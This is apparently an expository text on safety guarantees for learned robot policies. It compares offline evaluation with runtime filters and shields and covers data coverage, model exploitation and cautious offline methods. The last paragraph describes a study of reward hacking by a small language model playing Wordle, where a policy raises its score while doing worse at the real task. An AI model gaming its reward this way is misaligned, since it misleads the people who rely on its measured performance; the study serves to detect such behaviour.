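Perfect filters are rarely available, so Oh and colleagues tested two approximations on a simulated car, with two tasks and five training runs each. The first filter, which used a neural network's estimate of V, allowed some violations, but fewer than the two standard methods without a filter. The second simulated the proposed action followed by a backup policy, and required the car to stop safely. It allowed no violations during training, and the final policies performed at least as well as those of the standard methods. In a simulator, such a filter can predict the car's motion with the same dynamics that produce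 it, which a filter on a real car can't do.

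## What each method can guarantee, and how the two combine

An offline test and a runtime filter can each support a claim that a robot is safe, but the two claims cover different things.

### The two guarantees side by side

For an offline test, let J(π) be the policy's expected total cost per episode, D the logged data and U(D) the upper confidence bound that the engineers calculate from the data. The guarantee is

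Pr( J(π) ≤ U(D) ) ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability is over the data. If U(D) is within the budget B, the engineers can state with confidence 1 − δ that this fixed policy's average harm is below the limit.

*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) uses a cost of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so the average cost can serve as a failure probability. But it also discounts later costs, as is common in reinforcement learning. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a collision at step 200 counts only 13% as much as one at the start. A team that wants a true failure probability has to leave out the discount.

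For a filter, let Ω be the safe set, F the set of failure states and W the set of disturbances the engineers allow for. If the policy proposes action aₜ, the filter φ sends φ(xₜ, aₜ) to the motors, and the next state is f(xₜ, φ(xₜ, aₜ), wₜ). The guarantee is

xₜ is outside F for every t, every starting state in Ω, every policy, and every w₀, w₁, … in W

This holds because the filter sends only actions that keep the next state in Ω for every disturbance in W.

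| | Offline evaluation | Runtime enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Policy covered | One fixed policy | Any policy, even a faulty one |
| Starting states | Drawn as in the log | Every state in the safe set |
| What stays within the limit | Average harm over many episodes | The constraint, at every step |
| Treatment of chance events | Weighted by their probability | All those within the bound, however unlikely |
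| Basis for confidence | The sample of logged data | The bound on disturbances and model error |
| Needed from the model | Accurate probabilities along the policy's whole path | Limits that contain every possible next state |

Neither guarantee implies the other. The 20% robot policy is within its budget but still causes collisions. A filter built for a dry floor rules out collisions there, but its guarantee doesn't cover how often the floor is wet.

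### What each asks of its model

Offline evaluation with a learned model requires accurate probabilities for what happens next, while a filter requires only a list of the possible next states. Oh and colleagues define an action as safe if every next state with a non-zero probability is in the safe set, so the size of those probabilities doesn't affect whether the action counts as safe.

Suppose one pass in 10,000 crosses a puddle where the robot's brakes deliver 1 m/s² instead of 2 m/s². A learned model has no data on the puddle but is exact everywhere else. Its estimate of the collision probability is off by at most 1 in 10,000, which hardly matters for a budget of 50 in 10,000. But a filter that relies on the same model could let the robot hit the person at about 1.4 m/s.

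Conversely, if the engineers assume 1 m/s² everywhere, the filter is safe on every pass. But an offline evaluation using that figure would predict a collision whenever a robot brakes at the last safe moment for a dry floor, and so would reject acceptable policies.

Engineers can estimate a worst-case bound on the model's error from data. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) computes such a bound for each state and action, valid over the whole state space with a stated probability. Denser sampling tightens the bound. The filter's guarantee then also holds only with a stated confidence. The bound covers only the average next state, so a filter that must handle every disturbance needs a separate bound on the random variation around that average.

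Some filters also need a model that can compare actions. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, tested a filter for simulated robot arms controlled by policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The filter simulates the next ten actions the policy proposes. If it predicts a violation, such as knocking over an object, it simulates 15 alternatives from the same policy. If all of them look unsafe, it tries two simple fallback motions. With an exact copy of the simulator as its model, the filter raised the share of safe episodes in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points.

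Bolla then trained neural networks to predict violations. Given one safe and one unsafe case from different situations, the best network rated the unsafe case as riskier about 86% of the time. However, a network given only the situation, and not the proposed action, did just as well. When comparing a safe and an unsafe action in the same situation, the networks were right only 55% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a network can help flag dangerous situations, but it can't reliably pick the safe action.

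The networks had few examples from which to learn this skill, since only 1,641 of the 46,202 training situations offered both safe and unsafe actions. Ranking the alternatives also mattered less than it might seem for the policy Bolla studied most closely. A filter that tried only the fallback motions came within 0.8 points of the full filter's safety on one benchmark and 3.5 points on another, though it still used the exact simulator to compare those motions with the proposed action.

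### Harm too rare to count

If a policy fails in a fraction p of episodes, the chance of n independent episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. With no failures in 30,000 real episodes, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000. Each failure during the test raises the number of episodes they need:

| Failures during the test | Episodes needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
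|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

A policy has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. With a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, it has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 episodes without a failure. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same formula to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it does no worse, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

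The episodes must also be independent. If a warehouse runs 30,000 passes over 100 days and the floor is either wet or dry all day, it has only 100 independent samples of floor conditions. A hazard that depends on the floor could affect up to 3% of days without showing up in the test.

Simulated episodes are much easier to run, but they measure the failure rate in the model. A million rollouts without a failure show that this rate is below about 3 in a million. If the engineers know only that the real rate is within 1 in 1,000 of the model's, they can show that the real rate is below 1.003 in 1,000. That limit is about ten times too high to support a claim of 1 in 10,000.

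*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) describes two ways to close this gap. Engineers can assume a limit on the difference between simulation and reality, or measure the difference with paired trials, in which a robot moves the same box from the same starting position in both. Measurement helps most when the difference is nearly the same in every pair, even if it is large. But if the simulator never produces a failure, the difference in each pair is just the real outcome, so showing that the gap is below 1 in 10,000 takes the same 30,000 real episodes.

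*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) bases its safety guarantee on real data, so a poor simulator can't weaken the guarantee. The simulator's quality affects only how much real data a policy needs to pass. The method also covers an unlimited series of policy updates by keeping the sum of the tests' error probabilities finite. For example, a team could allow an error probability of 2.5% for the first test and halve it for each later test, so that the total never exceeds 5%.

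A filter's guarantee doesn't depend on an accident rate, but testing its assumptions raises the same counting problem. Suppose engineers test the brakes 300 times and always measure a deceleration of at least 1 m/s². With 95% confidence, this shows only that fewer than 1% of stops are weaker than that. To rule out rarer brake failures, they need many more tests or an argument from physics, such as a known minimum grip between the tyres and the floor. Brake tests are at least safer and faster to repeat than passes near people.

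### What only one of the methods can do

Offline evaluation can assess harm that builds up or appears late. A robot may pass people at a legal distance hundreds of times a day and make them so nervous that they stop using the aisle. Comparing several months of logs could reveal this effect. A filter can enforce a cumulative limit if engineers add a running total to the state, as in Tomashevskiy's collision-budget rule, but it can't do this for harm that nobody can measure until weeks later. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), warns that looking only a short way ahead can miss delayed hazards.

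Offline evaluation also lets engineers reject a policy, whereas a filter can only correct whatever policy is running, even if constant corrections keep the robot from finishing its task.

Runtime enforcement can handle events that are missing from the log. If a pallet falls into the aisle, the filter needs only the distance to the pallet and a valid stopping distance to brake the robot. An offline estimate can't account for falling pallets unless the log contains some or the engineers think to simulate them.

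But the filter can only enforce a rule that it can check against sensor readings, such as "keep at least half a metre away" rather than "don't frighten anyone". It also has to finish checking before the robot needs to act. Bolla's robots executed five actions in 0.25 s before the next decision. On a machine with eight virtual processors, the filter took 0.3 to 0.4 s on average to approve a safe proposal, and 5 to 8 s when it had to look for an alternative. The simulation could wait for the filter to finish, but a real robot would have moved by then.

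### Testing the policy and its filter as one system

A filter changes which states the robot visits, so a test of the policy alone doesn't describe the filtered robot. Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment. If the policy proposes action a in state s, the dynamics of the filtered environment are

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a))

Engineers can treat the policy and filter together as a new policy. Its probability of taking an action is the total probability of all proposed actions that the filter turns into that action. Any offline method can then evaluate the new policy.

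This can make evaluation much easier. The always-fast policy takes ten fast steps, a sequence the old policy produces once in 10 billion episodes, so the 10,000 logged episodes almost certainly contain no match. With Tomashevskiy's rule as a filter and a budget of 0.005, the robot takes eight slow steps and then two fast ones. The old policy produces that sequence with probability 0.9⁸ · 0.1² ≈ 0.0043, so about 43 of the logged episodes match exactly. That is still too few to measure a collision rate of 0.4%.

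A filter can also make evaluation harder. If it uses emergency braking and the old policy never braked hard, the log contains no evidence about what happens after hard braking, such as whether a forklift behind the robot can stop in time.

Bolla's experiment shows why the combination needs its own test. On one benchmark, the policy alone was safe in 70.5% of 200 episodes, and adding the filter raised this to 94.0%. Bolla paired each filtered episode with an unfiltered one that had the same task, layout and random choices. In these pairs, the filter made 50 unsafe episodes safe and 3 safe episodes unsafe. The filter also lowered task completion from 88% to 83%, but the share of episodes that were both safe and successful rose by 19.5 points.

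Once the filtered robot is in use, its log should record both the action the policy proposed and the action the robot took. Otherwise, engineers may credit the policy with the filter's corrections. Wang and colleagues warn that a system trained on such records may learn to treat a successful rescue as normal behaviour, which weakens the boundary that protected it.

### When one fault defeats both

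Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous action on 1 pass in 1,000, and the filter misses 1 dangerous action in 1,000. If these errors are independent, an accident happens on 1 pass in a million. But if the policy and filter share a camera that fails to show the person on 1 pass in 10,000, and neither can avoid a collision when that happens, the accident rate rises to about 101 in a million, almost all of it due to the camera. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Wang and colleagues point out that a shared map or internal representation of the scene can cause the same problem.

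An offline test can share the filter's wrong assumptions. If a simulator and a filter both assume braking of 2 m/s², the filter will prevent every collision in a million simulated rollouts, even if wet floors make real braking weaker. To check the filter's assumptions, engineers have to test it in a simulator with different dynamics or on real floors.

Bolla measured how errors in a filter's estimate of the scene affect its performance. When the filter's object positions had a median error of 3.18 mm, it lost 70% of its safety gain on one benchmark and 34% on another. A neural network that estimated positions from images had a median error of only 0.56 mm for objects the robot wasn't supposed to move, but some errors were much larger. In a quarter of decisions, these errors made the robot appear to have already broken a rule. The filter reacts only to new violations, so it could no longer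 warn about that rule. A low median error therefore doesn't show that a sensor is accurate enough for a filter.

The usual way to reduce the risk from shared faults is to give the filter its own source of evidence, such as a laser scanner that measures distance without a neural network. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) keeps its shield outside the learned part of the system and also measures how the two perform together. Separation can't remove the risk entirely, since dust or a power failure could disable both the filter's sensor and the learned system's.

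### Shields built from a dataset

A shield usually needs a known model, while offline methods have only data. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) calculate a shield from the logged data and use it to restrict the policies an offline algorithm may produce. They assume that the engineers know which states are unsafe, which are goals and which transitions are possible, but not how likely those transitions are.

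The method starts by giving each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single estimate. If the log contains N records of an action in some state, the range extends by

η = √( ln(2/δ_T) / (2N) )

on either side of the estimate, within the limits of 0 and 1. Here δ_T is the total permitted error probability δ divided by the number of possible transitions. The result is an interval model. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the true probabilities lie inside their ranges.

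The algorithm then calculates the chance of reaching a goal without passing through an unsafe state, using the worst probabilities within the ranges. A goal state has V = 1 and an unsafe state has V = 0. Elsewhere,

Q(s, a) = the lowest possible value of Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), with V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a)

where T can be any set of probabilities inside the ranges. The shield allows an action only if Q(s, a) > 1 − θ, where θ is the highest acceptable risk.

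For the warehouse robot, suppose the model treats all 10,000 logged fast steps alike and has three possible transitions: a fast step with a collision, a fast step without one, and a slow step. With δ = 0.1, the margin η is 0.014. The estimated collision probability is 0.002, so the worst-case probability is about 0.016. A shield would allow a fast step at θ = 0.02 but block it at θ = 0.005. Tighter statistical bounds exist, but Galesloot and colleagues chose this one for its simplicity.

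They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action the shield allows is also acceptable under the true dynamics. An action is acceptable if the robot could still keep its risk at or below θ by acting as safely as possible afterward. Like other probabilistic shields, this one limits the risk of each action separately, so the total risk can exceed θ.

Shielded SPIBB combines the shield with SPIBB, which keeps the old policy's behaviour wherever there is little data. The combined method first removes blocked actions from the old policy and divides their probability equally among the allowed ones. If the shield blocks "fast" at a spot with few recorded fast steps, the robot always goes slow there, whereas plain SPIBB would copy the old policy's occasional fast steps. The combined method therefore doesn't have to assume that the old policy was safe.

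The experiments covered four simulated problems, ranging from a 26-state river with a waterfall to a version of Pac-Man with about 118,000 states. Each setup had 1,000 trials with δ = 0.1, and the results include the average of the worst 1%. The shield generally helped most with small datasets and less as the data grew. In Pac-Man, the worst 1% of shielded runs scored better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On a slippery grid with holes, shielded policies trained on little data avoided the holes but also failed to reach the goal.

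With small datasets, the proof probably explains little of the benefit. The slippery grid has 64 states, four actions and about three outcomes per action, or roughly 750 transitions. With ten records of an action, the margin is 0.69, so the range covers most possible probabilities. Reducing the margin to 0.1 takes about 480 records of every action in every state. When no action meets the threshold, the method allows the actions that come closest to it, and the guarantee no longer applies. These actions may still be much better than those the unshielded policy would choose.

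More data can also make the shield less restrictive. As the ranges narrow, the worst case improves and more actions meet the same threshold. In some of the tests, the shielded version of the old policy got worse as the dataset grew, because the shield stopped blocking some of that policy's risky actions. Engineers therefore need to set θ to a level of risk they would accept even if they knew the dynamics perfectly.

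*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recalculates its shield as the system gathers experience. In most test environments, this shield allowed about as many violations during training as one with the true model. But the system has to explore to improve its model, which isn't an option where each violation could injure someone.

### An offline guard for medical treatment

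In medicine, automatic correction at the bedside may not be possible. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies the protection during training. The method learns which combinations of patient state and treatment the hospital records support. It then adds a penalty whenever a simulated patient falls outside those combinations, and searches for the best policy that keeps this penalty low. The paper calls the component a guardian and compares it with a shield, but it never intervenes in a patient's treatment.

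Staying close to the records doesn't ensure safety, because doctors sometimes make harmful choices. The method therefore also limits how often a patient's blood oxygen falls below 92% or urine output becomes too low.

Yan and colleagues tested it on 18,923 intensive-care stays of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, the policy chose a dose of fluid and a dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. The same algorithm almost never agreed with the doctors' decisions without the guardian, but the agreement rate was 55% with it. The estimated mortality with the guardian was 1.38%, compared with 6.32% for the doctors' treatment.

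That 78% reduction is an offline estimate, since no patient received the treatment. Adding the guardian to two other algorithms raised their estimated mortality, from 4.86% to 5.53% and from 4.81% to 5.17%. The guardian may have ruled out some good treatments, or the lower estimates may have relied on situations with too little data.

The theory gives only limited support. Yan and colleagues prove that a policy that meets the guardian's constraint will probably stay within the supported region for a chosen number of steps, but their experiments used a different kind of classifier from the one in the proof. They also bound the error in the policy's estimated value. With 13 patient measurements and two doses, one term in the bound requires about 270 million times as much data each time the model halves the distance over which it averages similar patients. A hospital would need much stronger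 evidence than this bound before using the policy to choose doses.

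## Data coverage, and policies optimised against the model

Even a log of 100,000 steps may cover a given policy poorly, especially if engineers optimised that policy inside a learned model.

### Measuring coverage

Researchers measure coverage by comparing how often things happen under the target policy and in the data. Let dₜ(s, a) be the target policy's occupancy at step t, and let μₜ(s, a) be the frequency of the same state and action in the data. The concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

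C = max over t, s and a of dₜ(s, a) / μₜ(s, a)

A coefficient of 1 means that the data match the target policy's behaviour. With a coefficient of 100, some combination of state and action is 100 times as common under the target policy as in the data. If the target policy does something that never happens in the data, the coefficient is infinite.

*A Tutorial* (Che, 2025), a survey of offline reinforcement learning theory, distinguishes single-policy coverage, which limits C for one policy, from all-policy coverage, which limits it for every possible policy. All-policy coverage is hard to achieve. In Go, for example, almost every position is reachable under some policy, so the data would have to include almost every position. Testing one fixed policy only requires data that covers that policy.

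### A robot with hot brakes

Suppose the warehouse robot's brakes heat up after three fast steps in a row. Each further fast step has a collision risk of 0.02 instead of 0.002, until a slow step lets the brakes cool. The old policy goes fast 10% of the time, so the probability that a given step and the three before it are all fast is 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. Only the last seven of the ten steps in an episode have three steps before them, so the log of 10,000 episodes holds about seven fast steps with hot brakes.

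The engineers' model still has a single collision rate of 0.002, so it predicts a risk of 2.0% for the always-fast policy. In reality, three of the policy's steps have a risk of 0.002 and seven have a risk of 0.02, so the chance of at least one collision is

1 − 0.998³ · 0.98⁷ = 13.7%

Testing the model on held-out data won't reveal the error. A held-out fifth of the log contains only one or two fast steps with hot brakes. There is an 87% chance that none of the seven such steps in the whole log ended in a collision. If none did, the wrong model fits those seven steps slightly better than the true one, because it gives a safe outcome a higher probability.

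In the example of the startled person, the log had about 900 fast steps that followed another fast step, so a better description of the state would have revealed the pattern. A better description isn't enough for the brakes, because the log has only seven steps with hot brakes, all of them safe. Even if the engineers gave hot brakes their own collision rate, those seven steps would be compatible at 95% confidence with any risk up to 35% per step. At 35%, the always-fast policy would have a collision in 95% of episodes.

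| New policy | Concentrability coefficient | Predicted collisions per 10,000 episodes | Real collisions per 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% fast | 16 | 40 | 42 |
| 50% fast | 625 | 100 | 179 |
| 100% fast | 10,000 | 200 | 1,460 |

The coefficient measures how many episodes of the old policy would record as much of the relevant data as one episode of the always-fast policy. To record 1,000 fast steps with hot brakes, the warehouse would need about 143 episodes of the always-fast policy, or 1.4 million of the old one.

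These coefficients apply when the state includes the number of recent fast steps. If it doesn't, all fast steps look alike, and the coefficient for the always-fast policy is only 1 / 0.1 = 10. A low coefficient is therefore reassuring only if the state includes everything that affects the risk.

### How much data a policy needs

No method can avoid this data requirement. Suppose two warehouses are identical except that hot brakes always work in one and always fail in the other. The always-fast policy is far more dangerous in the second warehouse, but logs from the two look the same unless they include a fast step with hot brakes. Only about one episode in 1,600 does, so a log of 1,000 episodes probably contains none. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) uses an argument of this kind to show that evaluation can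 require at least C samples on average. When the states and actions are few enough to list in a table, the coefficient C largely determines how much data an evaluation needs.

Larger problems have too many states to list, so engineers must generalise from the recorded states to others. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved that this can fail even under generous assumptions. They describe each state-action pair by d numbers, called features, and assume that every policy's expected future reward is a weighted sum of those features and that the data cover all d directions of the feature space as evenly as possible. Ordinary linear regression then works well for one-step episodes, but with H steps any method may need on the order of (d/2)ᴴ samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error.

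This happens because errors multiply. In Wang and colleagues' construction, the target policy passes through states that are missing from the log. The weighted sum links the values of those states to the recorded ones, but it multiplies errors by √(d/2) at each step, where d is the number of features. With eight features the factor is 2, so over ten steps a difference of 0.001 in the final reward becomes a difference of about 1 at the start. Detecting a difference of 0.001 in noisy rewards takes about a million samples. According to Wang and colleagues, efficient evaluation needs either data that resemble the target policy's own behaviour or much stronger assumptions about the features.

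Evaluation can need exponentially many episodes even when the concentrability coefficient is modest. Jia and colleagues constructed problems where this happens with only two actions, complete episodes from a single old policy, and a coefficient that grows only as a power of the horizon. It happens when each state appears at most once in the log and the candidate value functions assign the same values to states that behave differently. These states can't be distinguished, so they have to be pooled, and coverage in the pooled data can be exponentially worse.

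This result does not apply to learned models if the engineers start with a family of models that contains the true dynamics. The amount of data needed then depends on the coefficient and on how varied the family is. But Jia and colleagues note that such a family is often impractically large. The single-rate model of the robot has the opposite problem, since its family is small but does not contain the true dynamics.

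In 2026, Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, clarified which kind of coverage matters when the target policy's value is a weighted sum of features. They analysed a standard method called LSTDQ, which finds the weights by solving a system of linear equations. For large enough samples, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most roughly

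(V / (1 − γ)) · √( C_φ · ln(1/δ) / n )

where V is the largest possible return, 1 / (1 − γ) is the effective horizon and n is the number of logged steps. The new quantity is the feature-dynamics coverage:

C_φ = (1 − γ)² · φ₀ᵀ A⁻¹ Σ A⁻ᵀ φ₀

Here φ₀ contains the target policy's average features at the start of an episode, and Σ describes how the features vary in the data. A also accounts for how they change from one step to the next. An older alternative, based only on how close A is to being non-invertible, changed with the scale of the features and ignored where episodes start.

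If every state-action pair has its own feature, C_φ is the average of the occupancy ratio over the target policy's behaviour. For the always-fast robot, C_φ is about 7,000 if the features include the brakes' condition and 10 if they record only "fast" or "slow". In the second case, the real cost isn't a weighted sum of the two features, so the bound's main assumption is false even though the bound looks excellent. When the assumption holds, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to C_φ, and halving the error takes four times as much data.

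Choosing a policy is harder than evaluating one. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) studies logs that cover the best policy well but leave out other behaviour. In its example, engineers know that one of four candidate functions gives the correct values. The family of candidates is also complete, meaning that the update used in fitted Q methods never produces a function outside it. The engineers must find out which of two opening actions leads to the better group of states. They can detect a small difference Δ in immediate reward, which takes about 1/Δ² records, or wait until the same intermediate state appears twice, which takes a number of records close to the square root of the number of states. Even if the log contains whole episodes, a harder version of the problem can still require a number of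 episodes that grows as 2ᴴ, where H is the episode length. Knowing the best policy's value quite precisely may therefore not be enough to identify a policy that is safe to deploy.

### How optimisation finds a model's errors

So far, the warehouse has tested three policies that its engineers chose in advance. Suppose they instead search for the best policy inside the single-rate model, with the earlier penalty of 400 lost seconds per collision. Each fast step again appears to be worth +0.2, so the search returns the always-fast policy with a score of +2.0, but its real score is −48.4. The best policy in reality goes fast three times, slows down once to cool the brakes, and repeats. It scores +1.6 in both the model and the real warehouse, so the search ranks it below the always-fast policy.

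This happens because a search compares predicted scores, which include the model's errors. If 1,000 policies are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate will be about 3.2 standard deviations too high on average. Searching through a learned model is riskier because the search can reach behaviour that is rare in the log, where the errors tend to be largest. In terms of the simulation identity, the search tends to select policies whose one-step errors accumulate in the direction that raises the estimate.

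Researchers call this model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when engineers can adjust a policy's action probabilities freely, even by small amounts. The only exceptions are models that rank all the policies correctly and cases where every policy has the same value.

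The proof uses small changes to a policy. If a change raises the predicted value but lowers the real one, the model ranks the old and new policies in the wrong order. Avoiding this would require every small change to move both values in the same direction, and the model would then rank all policies correctly. The result also applies if the engineers consider only policies close to the best.

Many of these reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also limits their size. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 per step and the model's total-variation error is at most δ. The model and reality can't disagree about two policies by more than ε in both directions if

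effective horizon < √(ε / δ)

With a horizon of 100 steps, keeping such reversals below 1 point out of a possible 100 requires a one-step error of about 0.0001. With an error of 0.01, this condition gives no protection. The theory covers systems with finitely many states and actions, and the limit describes the worst case.

Real examples look much like the robot's. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner trained inside a fixed world model controlled a simulated arm that had to move a cube. Some of its grasps missed the cube, but the model still predicted that the cube would attach to the arm. Searching harder couldn't fix this, so the team ran the planner in the true simulator, added its failures to the training data, and retrained both the model and the planner. On the harder tasks, the success rate rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one world model and from 66.6%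 to 84.8% with another.

*WoVR* (2026), which trains robot policies in a video model, describes a similar drift towards imaginary successes in long rollouts. It starts rollouts close to the decisive moments, so that fewer errors build up before the robot touches an object. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) asks people to compare imagined rollouts, since people can easily spot gross violations of physics, and then adjusts the model to make the preferred rollouts more probable. The basic version needs a very large number of comparisons, so RENEW concentrates on where the model is most uncertain. A person would notice a cube that flies to the gripper, but would probably not notice if the model gave a collision risk of 0.002 when it should be 0.02.

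Exploitation also undermines the safety test if engineers use the same model for training and evaluation. A warehouse willing to accept a 3% risk would approve the always-fast policy, because the model used to train the policy also estimates its risk at 2.0%. A second model fitted to the same log, with the same description of the state, would give the same estimate.

### Penalties, caution and refusal

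The usual remedy is to make uncertain behaviour look worse. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes several methods that apply this principle to offline learning. MOPO trains a policy on a reduced reward:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ · uncertainty

MOReL discourages policies from entering uncertain regions by treating an uncertain step as the end of the episode, with a bad outcome. COMBO instead makes the value estimates more conservative.

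Suppose the warehouse treats any action with fewer than 50 similar records as a certain collision. If the state includes the brakes' condition, the log has about 73 records of a third fast step in a row but only seven of a fourth or later one. The search then returns the policy that is best in reality, which slows down after every three fast steps. If the state omits the brakes' condition, each fast step appears to have 10,000 similar records, so the rule has no effect.

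Another remedy is to keep the new policy close to the old one, as SPIBB does. A smoother version sets

π(a | s) ∝ β(a | s) · exp( û(s, a) / κ )

where β is the old policy, û is the model's predicted value of the action and κ sets the amount of caution. For the robot, κ = 0.2 gives a policy that goes fast 23% of the time, with a concentrability coefficient of about 29. With κ = 0.05, it goes fast 86% of the time and the coefficient is about 5,400. Staying close to the old policy doesn't require the model to recognise its own errors, but it also rules out most improvements.

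Engineers can also decline to judge a policy when coverage is too low, and the confidence bound of Thomas and colleagues has the same effect. Declining is right for the always-fast policy, but a strict rule also keeps good policies out of use until someone collects more data.

Penalties and refusals both depend on reliably detecting when the model is outside its data. An ensemble may not do this reliably, because its members can share a bias. Video generation models can also make confident predictions far from their training data.

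There is some evidence that world models do give useful warnings. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a video model on 200 simulated tasks and found that its errors were concentrated where data were scarce. In Pong, for instance, the ball could jump back into play after a point. They tested three warning signs:

- how much a predicted frame changes when the model decodes it into an image and encodes it again
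- how unstable the prediction is while the model is refining it
- how much predictions differ between random starting points

Each had a correlation with rollout quality of about 0.80 in absolute value across 9,000 held-out sequences, after adjustment for the amount of motion in the scene.

Those sequences came from the training tasks and from recorded behaviour. An optimised policy is a harder test because the search may favour the errors that the warning signs miss. Hansen and Wang also leave open whether their findings apply to much larger models or to real robots.

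### The CURE study

In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) measure coverage, which they call support, from the training data instead of relying on the model's own confidence. Their method, CURE, uses the ratio between the probabilities that the planner and the old policy give each action. In their tasks, such as pushing a block with a robot arm, the planner makes one choice and the world model generates a video of the result.

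Before trusting the planner, CURE compares it with every simple alternative that always takes the same action b. With û for predicted values and w for the support ratios, the certificate is

Cert(b) = average of [û(planner) − û(b)] − (model error) · ‖w_b − w_planner‖

The first part is the predicted advantage over b. The second part grows when the model is inaccurate or when the two choices differ on actions that are rare in the data. If the predicted advantage is 0.3 and the model error is 0.1, a support difference of 2 gives a certificate of +0.1 and the planner passes, but a difference of 10 gives −0.7 and the planner fails. In practice, the test allows a small tolerance below zero.

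The study scores decisions by regret, where 0 is the best available action and 1 is the average result of a random one. On a simulated tabletop task, 22% of decisions passed, with an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. When the same share of decisions was selected by a standard measure of image quality, the selected decisions had a higher regret than the others, at 0.49 compared with 0.26. The ordinary world model produced more realistic videos than CURE's but had 3.1 times the regret.

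Extra computation helped only where the data had enough support. With moderate support, comparing 128 candidate actions instead of 16 cut the regret of one version of the model from 0.39 to 0.18. With very low support, regret stayed at about 0.75 regardless of the number of candidates.

Kim and colleagues also compared CURE with cautious rules like those described above. They varied how often the old policy departed from its default action, and gave all the methods the same 300 additional recordings at the lowest rate of departure. The table shows average regret over four tasks.

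| Method | Old policy departs 0.5% of the time | 5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying near the old policy (SPIBB) | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Average prediction minus an uncertainty penalty | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Lower bound from ten models | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| CURE | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

Pessimism did fairly well, especially with ten models, so the model's uncertainty contained some information. New data made the largest difference at the lowest level of support, where CURE's regret would have been 0.60 without the extra recordings. In a separate comparison on the tabletop task, recording the actions with the least support led to a regret of 0.30, compared with 0.38 for recording those where the model was most uncertain. Recording all actions equally often did almost as well as recording the least supported ones, with a regret of 0.31, because almost every action lacked data.

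The certificate is limited as evidence of safety. It compares the planner's choice with other available actions, all of which may be dangerous. It applies to single choices rather than to a robot's ten steps, and it relies on estimates of the old policy and the model's error. It also passes fewer decisions where data are thin, only 4% at the lowest level of support and 37% at the highest.

### Forecasting whether an evaluation will work

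Ideally, engineers would know whether their log is good enough for an evaluation before running it. *When is Off-Policy Evaluation (Reward Modeling) Useful in Contextual Bandits?* (Sun, Chan et al., 2024) introduces DataCOPE, a method that forecasts the error of an offline estimate using only the dataset and the target policy. It applies to single decisions, such as which patient should receive a liver transplant.

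The method trains an ensemble of networks, each of which predicts a whole distribution of outcomes for a given case and action. It then splits the uncertainty in two:

total variance = variance of the networks' averages + average of the networks' variances

The first term reflects disagreement between the networks, which more data can reduce. The second reflects chance in the outcomes, which only better information about each case can reduce. An optional last step uses held-out records to learn how the two terms relate to actual errors. The result is a forecast for each case, so a hospital can see which groups of patients a proposed guideline would affect in ways it can't predict from its records.

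Like other ensembles, DataCOPE can miss errors caused by variables missing from the data. If the robot's records omit the condition of the brakes, the networks train on thousands of similar fast steps and all predict a risk of 0.002. The held-out records won't correct this, because they come from the old policy too. Therefore, although a forecast of high error is a good reason to distrust an evaluation, a forecast of low error is weaker evidence for trusting it.

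The blog post *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes a small experiment on whether engineers can also use poor coverage to tell what kind of policy they are dealing with. It concerns reward hacking, in which a policy raises its measured score while doing worse at the real task. The author trained a language model with half a billion parameters to play Wordle, a word-guessing game, and logged 2,000 games. Seven attempts to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning failed, so the author trained the hacking policies to imitate a script that exploited a flawed score.

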